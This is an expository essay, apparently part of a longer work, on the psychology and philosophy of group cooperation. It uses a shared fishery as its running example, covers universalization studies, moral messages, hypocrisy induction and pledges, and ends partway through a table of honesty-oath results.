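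Most participants gave the same answer every time, with 55% always accepting John's act and 18% never accepting it. The other 27% changed their answer with the number of interested people. Among them, acceptance fell most sharply at the threshold in the story they had read. Selecting people who change their answers guarantees a change but not where it happens, so the location of the drop still supports the model. The model also fitted these answers better when Levine and colleagues replaced the benefits stated in the story with those that another group of participants perceived.

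The 18% of people who never accepted the hook may have been objecting to the damage they expected from it rather than following a rule. A similar share, 14.6%, believed that even one hook would do damage.

The split is a warning for anyone who relies on universalization. Suppose the five fishers on the lake are drawn at random from these participants, and one wants 18 tons while the others keep to a cautious 8. On average, nearly three of the five would see nothing wrong with taking 18, however many others wanted to do the same. The group has a 21% chance of containing nobody whose judgment depends on how many people want the larger catch, and only a 13% chance of containing a majority of such people.

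The outlook is better than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, Levine and colleagues designed their stories so that John's act would do no harm, which left universalization as almost the only ground for objecting. On a real lake, members can rarely be sure that the others will hold back, so those who care only about outcomes may object too. Second, people may accept the argument when they hear it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. In a separate group, 86% found it a good explanation of why John was wrong to use a hook that everybody wanted, although the question presupposed that he was wrong.

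The group therefore has to present facts along with the argument, such as how much fishing the lake can sustain and how many people want to catch more. It should also expect some resistance to harmless exceptions, because a member who never accepts exceptions will say no even when only one fisher wants 18 tons.

### Children

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people reached this kind of reasoning only as adults, and usually only after training in philosophy. He based this on how people explained their judgments. Levine and colleagues instead studied the judgments themselves, in 191 children aged 4 to 11 whom they recruited on Boston Common.

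In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that the children like to walk on. In one version, he is the only one who wants a rock. In the other, all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. Children asked about the story were more likely to say that taking a rock was okay when only Jimmy wanted one, and their age made no detectable difference.

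The effect was modest. Of the 180 children who heard a story of each kind, 143 gave the same answer to both. Another 26 accepted the act only when interest was low, as universalization predicts, while 11 accepted it only when interest was high. Since some children evidently change their answers for other reasons, probably fewer than 26 were universalizing. Levine and colleagues caution that they did not test the full model on children.

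### When people think a rule may be broken

The stories about John supplied the facts that universalization needs, including how many hooks the lake could bear. Kwon and colleagues left such facts out of their study. They showed 49 people videos of the eight figures queuing for water. In each video, one figure left the queue, and people rated this from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). They had to imagine for themselves what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Another 50 people answered that question directly, and their answers closely matched the researchers' simulation (a correlation of 0.84).

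In one video, figures enter a narrow path to a well two at a time, and one leaves the queue and slips in behind the pair already on the path. Participants judged this wrong, as universalization predicts for a narrow entrance, even though it increases total welfare and equality and hardly harms anyone.

Kwon and colleagues used 39 maps to separate the actual effects of leaving the queue from what would happen if everyone felt free to leave (universalizability). The actual effects, such as changes in total welfare and in other people's places, accounted for about 70% of the variation in average judgments between maps. Adding universalizability raised the figure to about 79%. People seem to consider both what an act does and what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

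Every participant accepted leaving the queue in at least some of the videos, so none treated the rule against it as absolute. A group that writes a rule can expect its members to look for exceptions, and to grant one more readily if everyone could use it without trouble.

Universalizability significantly predicted the judgments of 64% of participants. The figure in the hook study was much lower, at 27%, but it counted only participants who switched between yes and no, whereas here a small but consistent shift in 39 graded ratings was enough. This study's sample was small, and all but one participant had grown up in the United States.

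The results do not establish how people evaluate the world they imagine. A version of the model that added up everyone's welfare fitted the judgments only slightly better than one that counted delays to individuals. The second version is closer to contractualism, the view that right acts follow rules people could agree on. *Resource-rational contractualism* (2023), by Levine and others, develops that idea into a broader theory of moral judgment in which universalization is one of the methods people use.

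### Moral messages in a public goods game

Participants in these studies had no real fish or water at stake. Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó (2014), in *“Do the Right Thing”*, tested whether a moral argument changes what people do with their own money. They had 320 students in Berkeley play a public goods game for twenty rounds. In each round, a student had 10 points and a new partner from a group of eight. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.4 and divided them equally between the two players, so each point contributed returned only 0.7 points to the student who gave it. Each player got 14 points if both contributed everything, and 10 if both contributed nothing.

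After ten rounds, a computer showed everyone in a group the same message, picked at random from five. The first stated the golden rule, that a moral act treats others as you would like them to treat you. The second was utilitarian and called an act moral if it maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs. The third only suggested contributing, and the fourth described the selfish player of game theory. Each of these four also stated the contribution it implied, which was 10 points for the first three and zero for the fourth. The fifth message was blank.

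| Message | Change from round 10 to round 11 (points) | Change in average contribution, rounds 11–20 against rounds 1–10 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Suggestion without a moral reason | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Selfish player | −0.09 | −1.08 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |

The golden rule immediately raised contributions from 1.11 points to 4.38, almost quadrupling them. But the plain suggestion produced more than half that increase, so part of the effect may come from naming a number or from a wish to please the experimenter. In that first round, the golden rule's advantage over the suggestion was statistically significant, but the utilitarian message's was not.

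Contributions then declined, and by the last rounds the groups with a moral message no longer gave significantly more than the others. Over all ten rounds, groups with the golden rule message gave 0.83 points more than groups with a blank message, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Groups with the utilitarian message gave 1.19 points more than those with a blank message (p = 0.02).

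Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspected that people were willing to go on contributing but could respond to a partner who didn't only by stopping too. In a second experiment, with 136 students, they let players give up a quarter of a point to take one point from their partner. Contributions still declined over the first ten rounds, so punishment alone did not sustain cooperation. A message stating the golden rule then raised contributions by 3.11 points, and ten rounds later they were still 1.93 points above their level just before the message. With a blank message, contributions ended slightly below that level.

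Two further experiments examined why the message works. When students knew that there was at most a 50% chance that any other player had seen the same message, the golden rule raised contributions by 1.52 points instead of 3.27. So the message works partly by changing what people expect of one another, and a group using a moral argument should make it where everyone can see that the others have heard it. But the message also affects people who have no reason to expect more cooperation from others. Students who knew that their partner had seen a blank message contributed 2.10 points more after reading the golden rule, compared with 0.26 more after seeing a blank message themselves. The 2.10-point increase is larger than the 1.52-point one even though these students had less reason to expect cooperation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because these students played only one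 round after the message and for higher stakes per point.

None of the messages included the question of what would happen if everyone did the same. In this two-player game, the golden rule gives the same answer as that question, because each player wants the other to contribute everything. In a threshold problem, the answers may differ. A cautious fisher who wouldn't mind if one neighbour took 18 tons can follow the golden rule and take 18 too, even though the lake couldn't support everyone who felt free to do so.

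Other appeals have had mixed results. *“Do the right thing” for whom?* (2020) reports that Brañas-Garza increased giving in a dictator game by telling the player dividing the money that the other player relied on them. Dal Bó and Dal Bó report that field experiments with moral appeals to taxpayers found no effect, apart from one early study that mixed the appeal with other influences. They suggest this may be because taxpayers act long after they read the message, or are suspicious of an authority that wants their money. Both problems could arise in a group if a member with an obvious interest makes the argument weeks before the others have to act.

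### Imagining oneself in the other role

The experiment in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024) comes closer to universalization. One player could leave the payoffs as they were or choose a selfish option that earned that player G and cost a passive second player L. In half of the decisions, players were told that they were the one to choose. In the other half, they decided before learning their role, after being told that they were equally likely to have either one.

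Chance assigned the roles in both cases, so only the reminder differed. People chose the selfish option significantly less often with the reminder, and more often when the instructions described the same decision as selling a defective good to a buyer.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's explanation uses *homo moralis*, a player who gives weight κ to the payoff they would get if the other player did the same as they did. Let G be the player's gain from the selfish option, L the other player's loss, and b how much the player dislikes being ahead. Without a reminder, a player who gives no thought to the other role takes the selfish option if G ≥ b(G + L). A player who considers both roles takes it only if G − κL ≥ b(G + L), because they also imagine being on the losing side of the same choice. Suppose the gain is 10, the loss is 20 and b is 0.3, so the right-hand side is 9. Without the reminder,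 the player takes the money because 10 is more than 9. With the reminder and a κ of 0.1, the left-hand side falls to 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, and the player refuses.

The result fits this account but does not prove it. The reminder might also work by making people feel more sympathy for the passive player, which would amount to a higher b. The distinction matters less in practice, because a group can ask its members to choose a rule before they know who will get the best fishing spot.

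### How much weight people give to the universal rule

*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) used 18 short two-player games to measure κ separately from dislike of inequality. Each of the 136 participants in Tilburg decided what to do in both roles and reported what they expected others to do.

A trust game can reveal a Kantian motive. The first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or invest. After an investment, the second player can share, which gives each of them R points, or keep most of the points and leave the first player with 10. A first player who is sure that the other will not share expects only 10 points from investing, so R should not affect their choice. It does affect a Kantian who would share in the second role, because they also consider what they would get if the other player used the same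 strategy, which is R. If they don't mind ending up with less than the other player, they invest when κ, the weight they give this Kantian motive, is at least 1/3 for an R of 50, or at least 1/5 for an R of 70. Someone who starts to invest when R rises, despite expecting to lose by it, therefore shows signs of a positive κ.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ at about 0.1 for the average participant. They excluded 24 people whose choices gave extreme estimates. When they divided the remaining 112 into two or three types, every type had a κ of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, although the types differed in how they felt about being ahead or behind. Under a different assumption about attitudes to risk, the estimates rose to about 0.2.

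The researchers also looked for the model that best explained each person's choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. It included κ for only 21 of the 112 people (19%), so the overall result does not mean that everyone is slightly Kantian. By comparison, the best model included a dislike or liking of being ahead for 77 people, and pure self-interest was best for another 21. With only 18 games per person, this analysis could easily miss a weak Kantian motive. However, adding κ to individual models that used inequality preferences alone raised the share of choices they correctly predicted in games left out of the estimation only from 55.2% to 55.5%. It helped more in some of the models that assumed risk aversion.

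A weight of 0.1 is too small to sustain cooperation by itself. In the public goods game with five players and a doubled pot, each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player, but if everyone contributes a coin, each gets back 2. A player motivated only by money and the universal rule contributes if (1 − κ)(0.4 − 1) + κ(2 − 1) is at least zero, which requires a κ of at least 0.375. At 0.1, this player keeps the coin unless something else, such as a dislike of being ahead or the prospect of punishment, makes up the difference.

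## Asking members to justify themselves to the group

Most people give the universal rule little weight when they choose privately. A group can try to change that by having each member explain their choice to the others. Suppose a fisher wants to catch 15 tons a month and has to say why. "Because it suits me" may be honest, but it gives the other four no reason to agree.

To persuade anyone, a fisher needs a reason that doesn't depend on who is speaking, such as "There are six of us at home, and we should divide the fish by the number of mouths." Any other household can use the same reason, so the speaker has in effect proposed a rule.

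### Habermas and the agreement of everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made this kind of exchange the test of a valid norm. According to his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a practical discourse, a discussion about what they ought to do. Under a second principle, they would have to accept the consequences that the norm would foreseeably have for each person's interests if everybody observed it, and prefer these to the consequences of the known alternatives.

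The discussion must let anyone able to speak take part, question any claim, make new ones and say what they want or need, and nobody may use pressure to stop them. If four fishers accept a rule because the fifth owns the only dock, their agreement doesn't make the rule valid.

A follower of Kant can test a maxim alone, but Habermas wants people to test it together, because someone who reasons alone easily misjudges what others need. A fisher who lives alone may think 10 tons each is obviously fair, and learn only from the discussion that 10 tons won't support a household of six through the winter.

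Political theorists have built a model of democracy on similar ideas. Cristina Lafont describes its ideal as political decisions based on public deliberation among citizens. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) requires at a minimum that participants appeal to reasons acceptable to others. Lafont defends the ideal as coherent but points out that this does not show it is feasible or desirable.

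Feasibility is the harder problem for a small group too. Habermas's test is whether people could accept a rule in a fair discussion, and how they respond at one meeting doesn't establish that. A fisher may give in because it is late, or hold out in the hope of a better deal. When no rule suits everyone, Habermas allows a compromise if the bargaining is fair. His principle is perhaps most useful for checking a decision that seems settled. The group can ask who is affected but absent, and what any member who hasn't spoken stands to lose.

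### Elster and the civilizing force of hypocrisy

Habermas describes people who sincerely want to agree, but public debate can also constrain selfish people. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster contrasts theories that treat the private, secret vote as the decisive political act with others that deny politics is private in this way. A speaker in an assembly has to give reasons, which a secret ballot doesn't require. Through what Elster later called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", selfish speakers have to argue as if they cared about everyone, and this limits what they can get.

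He explains the limit by two constraints, one of which is consistency. Suppose the household of six wins its argument for 2.5 tons a person, or 15 tons in total, and three of the children then move to the city. The household can hardly announce that need no longer matters, so its limit falls to 7.5 tons.

Elster calls the other the imperfection constraint. Listeners grow suspicious of a principle that matches the speaker's interest too closely. The household of six would gain most from a rule that gave extra fish only to families of six or more, but everyone would see why it had proposed that rule. The household does better to argue for a limit per person, which also raises the limit for the household of five from 10 tons to 12.5. Neither constraint requires the speaker to believe the argument, so Elster (2005) can treat argument as something people use strategically in *L'usage stratégique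 de l'argumentation*.

Members who must justify themselves to the group can still choose the principle that suits them. The large household appeals to need, the owner of the big boat to what the boat cost, and the oldest fisher to forty years on the lake. These reasons are all general, but each favours the person who gives it. The need to be consistent restrains speakers only if the same question comes up again and somebody remembers what they said, so it makes sense for the group to record the reason for each decision along with the decision.

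An audience discourages openly self-interested bargaining, but it also makes speakers reluctant to change their minds. Elster compared the convention that drafted the American constitution behind closed doors in 1787 with the French assembly that began work on a constitution in front of public galleries two years later. James Madison later recalled that the American delegates could revise their opinions freely because they had not committed themselves in public. A group on a lake should likewise let members change their minds before it holds them to what they said.

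### When to ask, who should listen and what to ask about

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, want accuracy, and care more about how people reached a judgment than about which judgment they reached. Lerner and Tetlock returned to these conditions in a 2003 review, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*.

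Accountability can do harm when the conditions aren't met. Hall (2015) notes that it has both strengthened and weakened cognitive biases, and that researchers have linked it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

**Before or after deciding.** In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. The bias disappeared among people who knew before reading that they would have to explain it, but not among those who found out afterward. Tetlock and two colleagues later found that when people had to explain an opinion they had already committed to, they used the extra thought this prompted to defend it.

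A fisher who has already landed 18 tons is in much the same position, and admitting a mistake may also mean giving up fish. The group will learn more by asking for reasons before the boats go out.

**A known or an unknown audience.** Tetlock also asked people for their thoughts on issues such as capital punishment. Those who expected to justify themselves to a liberal or a conservative moved towards that listener's views. Those who knew nothing about the listener considered more sides of the question.

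Later work suggests that this happens among professionals as well as students in laboratories. *Diverging Effects of Accountability in a Managerial Context* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

Five fishers who have shared a lake for years already know one another's opinions, but they can still write down their reasons before anyone speaks, or draw lots to decide who will question whom. An audience with opposed interests also helps, because a speaker can't please both the large household and the owner of the big boat with the same argument.

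People can answer for how they decided or for how things turned out. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less inclined to put more money into a failing product when they expected to be evaluated on how they decided rather than on the results. Someone who answers only for results has a motive to rescue a bad decision. In a lake fishery, results also depend on luck, since disease can halve the fish stock even in a month when everyone kept the rule.

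Answering for results also has advantages where people get frequent feedback. In a ten-month tournament that Tetlock helped run, with more than a thousand forecasters, those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully.

This suggests that the fishers should explain beforehand which rule they are using and what facts it depends on. Afterwards, they should answer for their own catch rather than for the state of the lake, because no fisher controls the lake alone. A fisher who lands 20 tons shouldn't be excused for having explained well why 10 was right.

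### Preaching a rule and remembering one's lapses

Elster's speakers are bound because others may catch them in an inconsistency. In hypocrisy induction, a technique developed by the psychologist Elliot Aronson and his colleagues, people are led to notice their own inconsistency. They first urge others to do something they already believe in, and then recall times when they failed to do it themselves. Fointiat (2008), in *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, describes the aim as getting people to change their behaviour to match what they preach. The original explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, in this case "I am an honest person" and "I don't do what I tell others to do."

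Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, tried the technique on college students. All wrote a speech in favour of condoms. Half only rehearsed it, while the others recorded it on video for what they believed was an AIDS prevention programme in high schools. Within each half, some also recalled times when they had not used a condom. Students who both recorded the speech and recalled these times expressed the strongest intention to use condoms more often.

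People don't always act on their intentions, so Jeff Stone, Aronson and others repeated the study and gave 72 students a chance to buy condoms at a large discount. Of those who had both made the recording and recalled their lapses, 83% bought some, compared with 50% of those who only recalled lapses, 33% of those who only made the recording and 44% of those who did neither. Making the recording alone did not increase purchases in this experiment. Each group had only about 18 students, though, so 83% means just 15 buyers.

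Nobody could observe whether the students used the condoms. In *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992) chose showering, which a researcher could watch, at a university sports centre in California during a drought. A student posing as a member of the campus water office stopped 80 female swimmers, one at a time, on their way from the pool to the showers. All of them said they favoured saving water.

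She then randomly assigned each swimmer to one of four groups. The first answered questions that brought out their wasteful habits, such as whether they *always* turned off the water while soaping. The second printed their names with a thick pen on a flyer that urged people to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" The third answered the questions and then signed the flyer, and the fourth did neither. A second researcher, who did not know which group each swimmer was in, was already in the open shower room with a waterproof stopwatch.

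| Treatment (20 swimmers each) | Average time with water running (seconds) | Turned the water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and flyer | 220.5 | 14 |
| Flyer only | 241.1 | 14 |
| Questions only | 248.3 | 14 |
| Neither | 301.8 | 7 |

Swimmers who did both ran the water for 81 seconds less than those who did neither, a reduction of 27%. Their behavior changed even though they didn't know anybody was timing them. The shower room already had a large sign with instructions to take shorter showers, so the technique had an effect beyond that of the sign.

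But shower times varied so much that the true reduction could plausibly be anything from a second or two to more than two and a half minutes. The evidence that both steps are necessary is even weaker. Swimmers who did both did not take significantly shorter showers than those who only signed or only answered questions, and there was no significant extra effect from combining the two. The same number of swimmers turned off the water in all three treatment groups. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that either step alone may make people feel mildly hypocritical. It is equally possible that any brief conversation about saving water has some effect.

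Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies. Hypocrisy induction increased both good intentions and the behaviour itself, compared with control groups. Recalling lapses without advocating anything also seemed able to increase both. Advocacy looked more important in a further analysis, where the technique had a moderate effect in 16 studies that strongly emphasised the standard, but a weak or undetectable effect in 19 that emphasised it weakly. A group that only asks its members to confess past overfishing may see some improvement, but it will probably do better if members first explain clearly what the rule is and why it exists.

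#### Discomfort or distance from the norm

Researchers disagree about why hypocrisy induction works. The pooled studies could not show that it causes discomfort, because too few of them measured discomfort. Psychologists at many laboratories have also repeated a classic experiment on dissonance, having students write an essay in favour of raising tuition fees. Dissonance theory predicts that students' attitudes will shift further towards the essay's position if they have a choice about writing it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that attitudes did shift, but no further among students who had a choice. The replication did not involve hypocrisy induction, so it weakens the usual explanation without contradicting the results of the hypocrisy studies.

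A newer explanation is that people notice how far they have departed from a social norm. In the five studies in *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, with 774 participants, people with stronger beliefs about the norm responded more strongly. Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022), in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, tested the idea on 80 French students. Some read that most students at their university did not discriminate against French people of foreign origin, some read that most disapproved of such discrimination, and some read both. These students then recalled times when they had discriminated, while a control group read and recalled nothing.

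Students who had read both offered an average of 45 minutes of their time to an anti-discrimination association, compared with 10.5 in the control group and less than 31 in the groups that had read one. Their behaviour changed less. In a computer ball-throwing game, they threw about 32% of their balls to a Black player, compared with 30% in the control group, and the predicted trend across the groups could be due to chance. They did include this player sooner. Mauduy and colleagues point out that only a minority of studies of the technique measure behaviour, so the large changes in what people say they will do deserve some suspicion.

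If this explanation is right, the technique depends on a norm that members already recognise. It also helps if members hear both what others do and what others approve of. These correspond closely to Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation.

### How public justification goes wrong

**Reasons invented afterwards.** A fisher who has decided to take 18 tons can usually find a respectable reason later. The others can recognize this when the fisher's reasons change but the conclusion doesn't. For example, if they show that the lake can't spare the fish, the fisher cites the cost of fuel, and then a bad season last year. It helps to ask "What would have made you take less?", because someone who reasoned beforehand can generally answer.

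The red-boat rule is a crude example of a rule made to fit the speaker. A subtler one uses a relevant feature but sets the cut-off where the speaker needs it. For example, someone whose boat is thirteen years old might propose extra fish for boats older than twelve. The group can ask the speaker to defend that number without mentioning their own boat.

A member may justify the same claim with different principles, depending on who is listening. Someone who talks about need to a large household and about investment to the owner of a big boat is looking for allies. Members can spot this by comparing what they were told, or prevent it by having everyone give their reasons at one meeting.

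**Excuses and resistance.** People who fall short of what they advocate can ease their discomfort by deciding that the lapse was trivial. Fointiat, Somat and Grosbras (2011) studied this response in *Saying, But Not Doing*. They also studied blaming the discomfort on something else, which did not seem to give lasting relief. Odou, Darke and Voisin (2018), in *Promoting pro-environmental behaviours through induced hypocrisy*, found that induced hypocrisy had less effect once people had affirmed other values important to them. For example, a fisher reminded that he overfished last month may reply that he is a good father, and feel better without catching less. Pressure can also backfire. Dickerson and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which some people sabotaged signs about shorter showers and took very long ones.

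**Moral licensing.** Someone who has just argued well for the limit may feel entitled to an exception. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and Ferguson (2024) reviews research on when a moral act leads to more of the same and when it leads to the opposite. Pooled results from 115 experiments suggest that licensing happens mainly when other people saw the first good act, as they usually do in a group that asks for public reasons. Judging others harshly also does not reliably show that someone will behave well. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, people who showed more hypocritical blame were less willing to make an effort to help others.

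### Batson's coin

The American psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who want to appear fair without making the sacrifices that fairness requires. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1997, each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger, who would believe that chance had decided. One task earned raffle tickets, while the other was dull and earned nothing. In the first experiment, 16 of 20 participants took the better task, although only one of the 20 thought this was the most moral choice.

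Batson's team then told new participants that most people considered a coin flip the fairest method, gave them a coin and left them alone. Ten flipped it and ten didn't. In each group, nine took the better task. With a fair coin, nine of ten people would win the toss only about 1% of the time. About five of the ten who flipped should have lost, so roughly four of those five must have ignored the result or reinterpreted it. Those who flipped the coin still rated their decision as more moral than those who didn't flip rated theirs.

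Later experiments labelled the sides of the coin so that participants could not decide after the flip what heads meant, but the bias remained. It disappeared when participants sat in front of a mirror, and about half of those who flipped the coin gave the better task to the other person.

These results are a serious problem for the idea that stating a fair rule makes people follow it. Batson's participants knew the fair procedure, and half of them made a show of following it, but most kept the better task for themselves. The swimmers in California were also unaware of being watched, yet they used less water. They may have done so because they had compared the rule with their own habits minutes earlier, and a mirror may prompt a similar comparison. The size of the sacrifice may also matter, since giving up a minute of warm water is easier than giving a stranger the better task.

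It is uncertain how long such changes last, since the showers began almost immediately after the conversation by the pool. Mauduy and Mange (2023), in *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm*, followed 191 middle-school pupils for a month and found stronger intentions to defend victims of bullying, especially when the procedure stressed a subjective norm, meaning what people who matter to them expect. But the study measured intentions, which people may not act on. In a 1972 study that Dickerson and colleagues cite, 94% of 500 people said they favoured taking responsibility for litter, but only 2% picked up a piece that the researcher had left for them to find.

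A group should therefore expect public reasons to improve what its members say more reliably than what they do. If the fishers draw lots for the best spot, they should agree in advance what each lot means and draw where everyone can see. They should also compare what members report with evidence that members can't easily shape. Suppose each of the five explains why 10 tons is the right limit and reports a catch of exactly 10. If the lake was full at the start of the month, refills only to 90 tons, and nothing else has harmed the fish, then 45 tons were left in the water and 5 tons of the catch went unreported.

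## How to obtain a pledge: wording, audience and free choice

Fishers who have agreed that 10 tons is the right limit, and explained why, still haven't told one another what they will do. They can do that by making a pledge. Muttering "I'll go easy on the fish" on the way out of a meeting is unlikely to have the same effect as signing a statement of how many tons they will land in May.

Psychologists have several explanations of how a pledge might change the person who makes it, apart from any information it gives others. On the consistency account, people may dislike acting against their own words. On the self-image account, they treat the pledge as evidence of what kind of person they are, and go on acting like that person. Lokhorst (2009), in *Using Commitment to Improve Environmental Quality*, adds that a pledge may work through norms, either the pledger's own or other people's. The best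 kind of pledge depends on which of these effects is at work, because consistency and self-image can affect someone who pledges alone, whereas other people's expectations matter only if they know about the pledge.

Lokhorst reviewed studies in which people pledged to recycle, save energy or change how they travelled. The results were mixed, and pledges worked more often when combined with another treatment. The results were more encouraging in a 2013 meta-analysis by Lokhorst and four colleagues, in which people who had pledged changed more than control groups did, including at later follow-ups. But where a control group received no visit or call, the difference may be due to the attention that came with the pledge rather than the pledge itself.

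### Public or private

The idea of changing habits through a group decision goes back to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. During the Second World War, he wanted American housewives to cook hearts, kidneys and sweetbreads, because other meat was scarce. Some groups heard a lecture, while others discussed what put them off these meats. At the end of the discussion, the women willing to try one in the coming week raised their hands. Afterwards, 32% of the women in the discussion groups had served a meat they had never served before, compared with 3% of those who heard the lecture.

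Lewin's method combined discussion, a decision, a public show of hands and the sight of other hands going up. The women in the discussion groups also knew that somebody would later ask what they had cooked. In 1955 Edith Bennett tested some of these elements separately by asking students to volunteer for psychology experiments. Discussion worked no better than a lecture, and raising a hand in public worked no better than deciding anonymously. Being asked to decide helped, and so did believing that most of the group had decided the same way. That belief is close to Bicchieri's empirical expectation, and a show of hands is one way to create it.

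In another early experiment published the same year, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked 101 students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing wrong answers that seemed to come from other students. Some had first written down their own answer, either on a sheet they would throw away or on a signed sheet for the experimenter. Both groups gave in to the wrong answers much less often than students who had written nothing, and signing made little further difference. Students who wrote on a child's erasable pad and wiped it clean fell in between. So people will defend a position that nobody else has seen if they have written it down. They would defend a wrong answer just as stubbornly, so the group should settle its rule before asking for pledges.

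The best-known evidence that pledges work better with an audience comes from research on household energy use. In the 1970s Michael Pallak and William Cummings asked homeowners in Iowa City to promise to use less gas or electricity. They told some that their names would be made public and assured others that they would stay anonymous. Only the homeowners who expected to be named used less than households that had made no promise.

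Pallak and two colleagues continued this work, and the psychologist Robert Cialdini retells one result in his book *Influence*. Families who expected to see their names in the newspaper used 12.2% less gas in the first month. They then learned by letter that the newspaper would not print their names, and they saved 15.5% for the rest of the winter. Cialdini thinks they saved more because they could now give themselves all the credit. But the letter was also another reminder, and the studies were small.

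Bennett's students heard or saw a decision once, while the Iowa families expected to remain publicly known as energy savers. That may explain why publicity helped with the families but not with the students. The five fishers should pledge in front of one another because a private pledge cannot reassure anybody else, but they should expect the monthly tally of catches to help more than the ceremony.

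### Freely made or required

A group learns very little about who will cooperate if it requires everyone to pledge. Suppose the others think there is a 60% chance that a certain fisher will keep the catch limit, and that 90% of people who would keep it are willing to pledge, compared with 50% of those who wouldn't. If the fisher pledges freely, their estimate rises to 73%. If the fisher refuses, it falls to 23%. If nobody can refuse, it stays at 60%.

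Free choice might also affect the pledger, because someone who chose to sign can hardly say "They made me sign". This claim about commitment is standard, but it rests on dissonance theory, and having a choice made no difference in the multi-laboratory replication. Professional oaths are often compulsory anyway. Since 2015, for example, the Netherlands has required everyone who works in its financial sector to swear to put the interests of clients and society above their own.

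Rewards may weaken a pledge in a similar way. Lokhorst surveyed 85 Dutch arable farmers about conservation measures such as leaving strips of wild plants along their fields. Farmers who saw themselves as conservationists were more likely to intend to do unpaid conservation, but this self-image did not seem to affect their intentions for government-subsidised work. In a separate experiment, Lokhorst gave some farmers advice tailored to their land and gave others both tailored advice and a request to make a public commitment. The combination was especially effective at increasing the time farmers spent on conservation and the amount of unsubsidised habitat they set aside, but its effects on subsidised work were weaker. No group made a commitment without receiving advice, so the experiment cannot show what a pledge does alone.

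People also have to want a pledge system. In two laboratory studies of public goods, Lokhorst found that two kinds of people were likely to invest in one: those who generally distrust others but expected this group to contribute, and those who generally trust others but expected this group not to. The rest were probably less willing because trusting people who expect cooperation see no need for pledges, and distrustful people who expect none see no point in them. Someone who proposes a pledge to a suspicious group might therefore begin with evidence that most members already cooperate.

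### Written or spoken

In the early 1980s Anton Pardini and Richard Katzev asked about thirty households to recycle newspapers. One group received only information, another agreed aloud to recycle, and a third signed a statement committing to it. Both kinds of commitment increased recycling while the programme lasted, but only the households that had signed kept it up afterwards. Each group had only about ten households, so this is weak evidence.

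Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) made a far larger comparison of honesty oaths, in which people promise to tell the truth before they can gain by lying. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, they tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Their preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (2024), gives detailed results. Participants who retyped the oath paid 86.7% of the tax they owed, and those who only ticked a box paid 85.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The most effective oath, however, raised the share paid by 12.6 percentage points over no oath among those who retyped it, and by 5.0 points among those who ticked a box.

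Copying out a sentence takes a group of five only a minute and gives them a document they can read aloud or consult when their memories differ.

### Which words work

Participants in the oath experiment earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their earnings. The researchers took 35% of the reported amount as tax and gave it to the Red Cross, so anyone who under-reported kept more and the charity got less. The researchers measured compliance as the share of true income that participants reported.

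The team started with 98 suggestions and voted to keep the 20 that seemed most promising. They added a plain oath, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and a control group that took no oath. Most of the other oaths were the plain one with a sentence or phrase added.

| Oath | Average compliance (%) | Participants who under-reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 31.3 |
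| Plain | 85.0 | 27.5 |
| Names the act: reporting final income from the sorting task | 89.7 | 18.5 |
| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4 | 21.5 |
| Dishonest reports take money from the Red Cross | 88.5 | 22.2 |
| Dishonest reporting is fraud | 88.2 | 22.2 |
| Most people think honest reporting is right | 87.0 | 24.3 |
| 89% of earlier participants were honest | 86.7 | 23.4 |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7 | 27.8 |
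| Sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5 | 28.1 |
| To earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7 | 28.8 |

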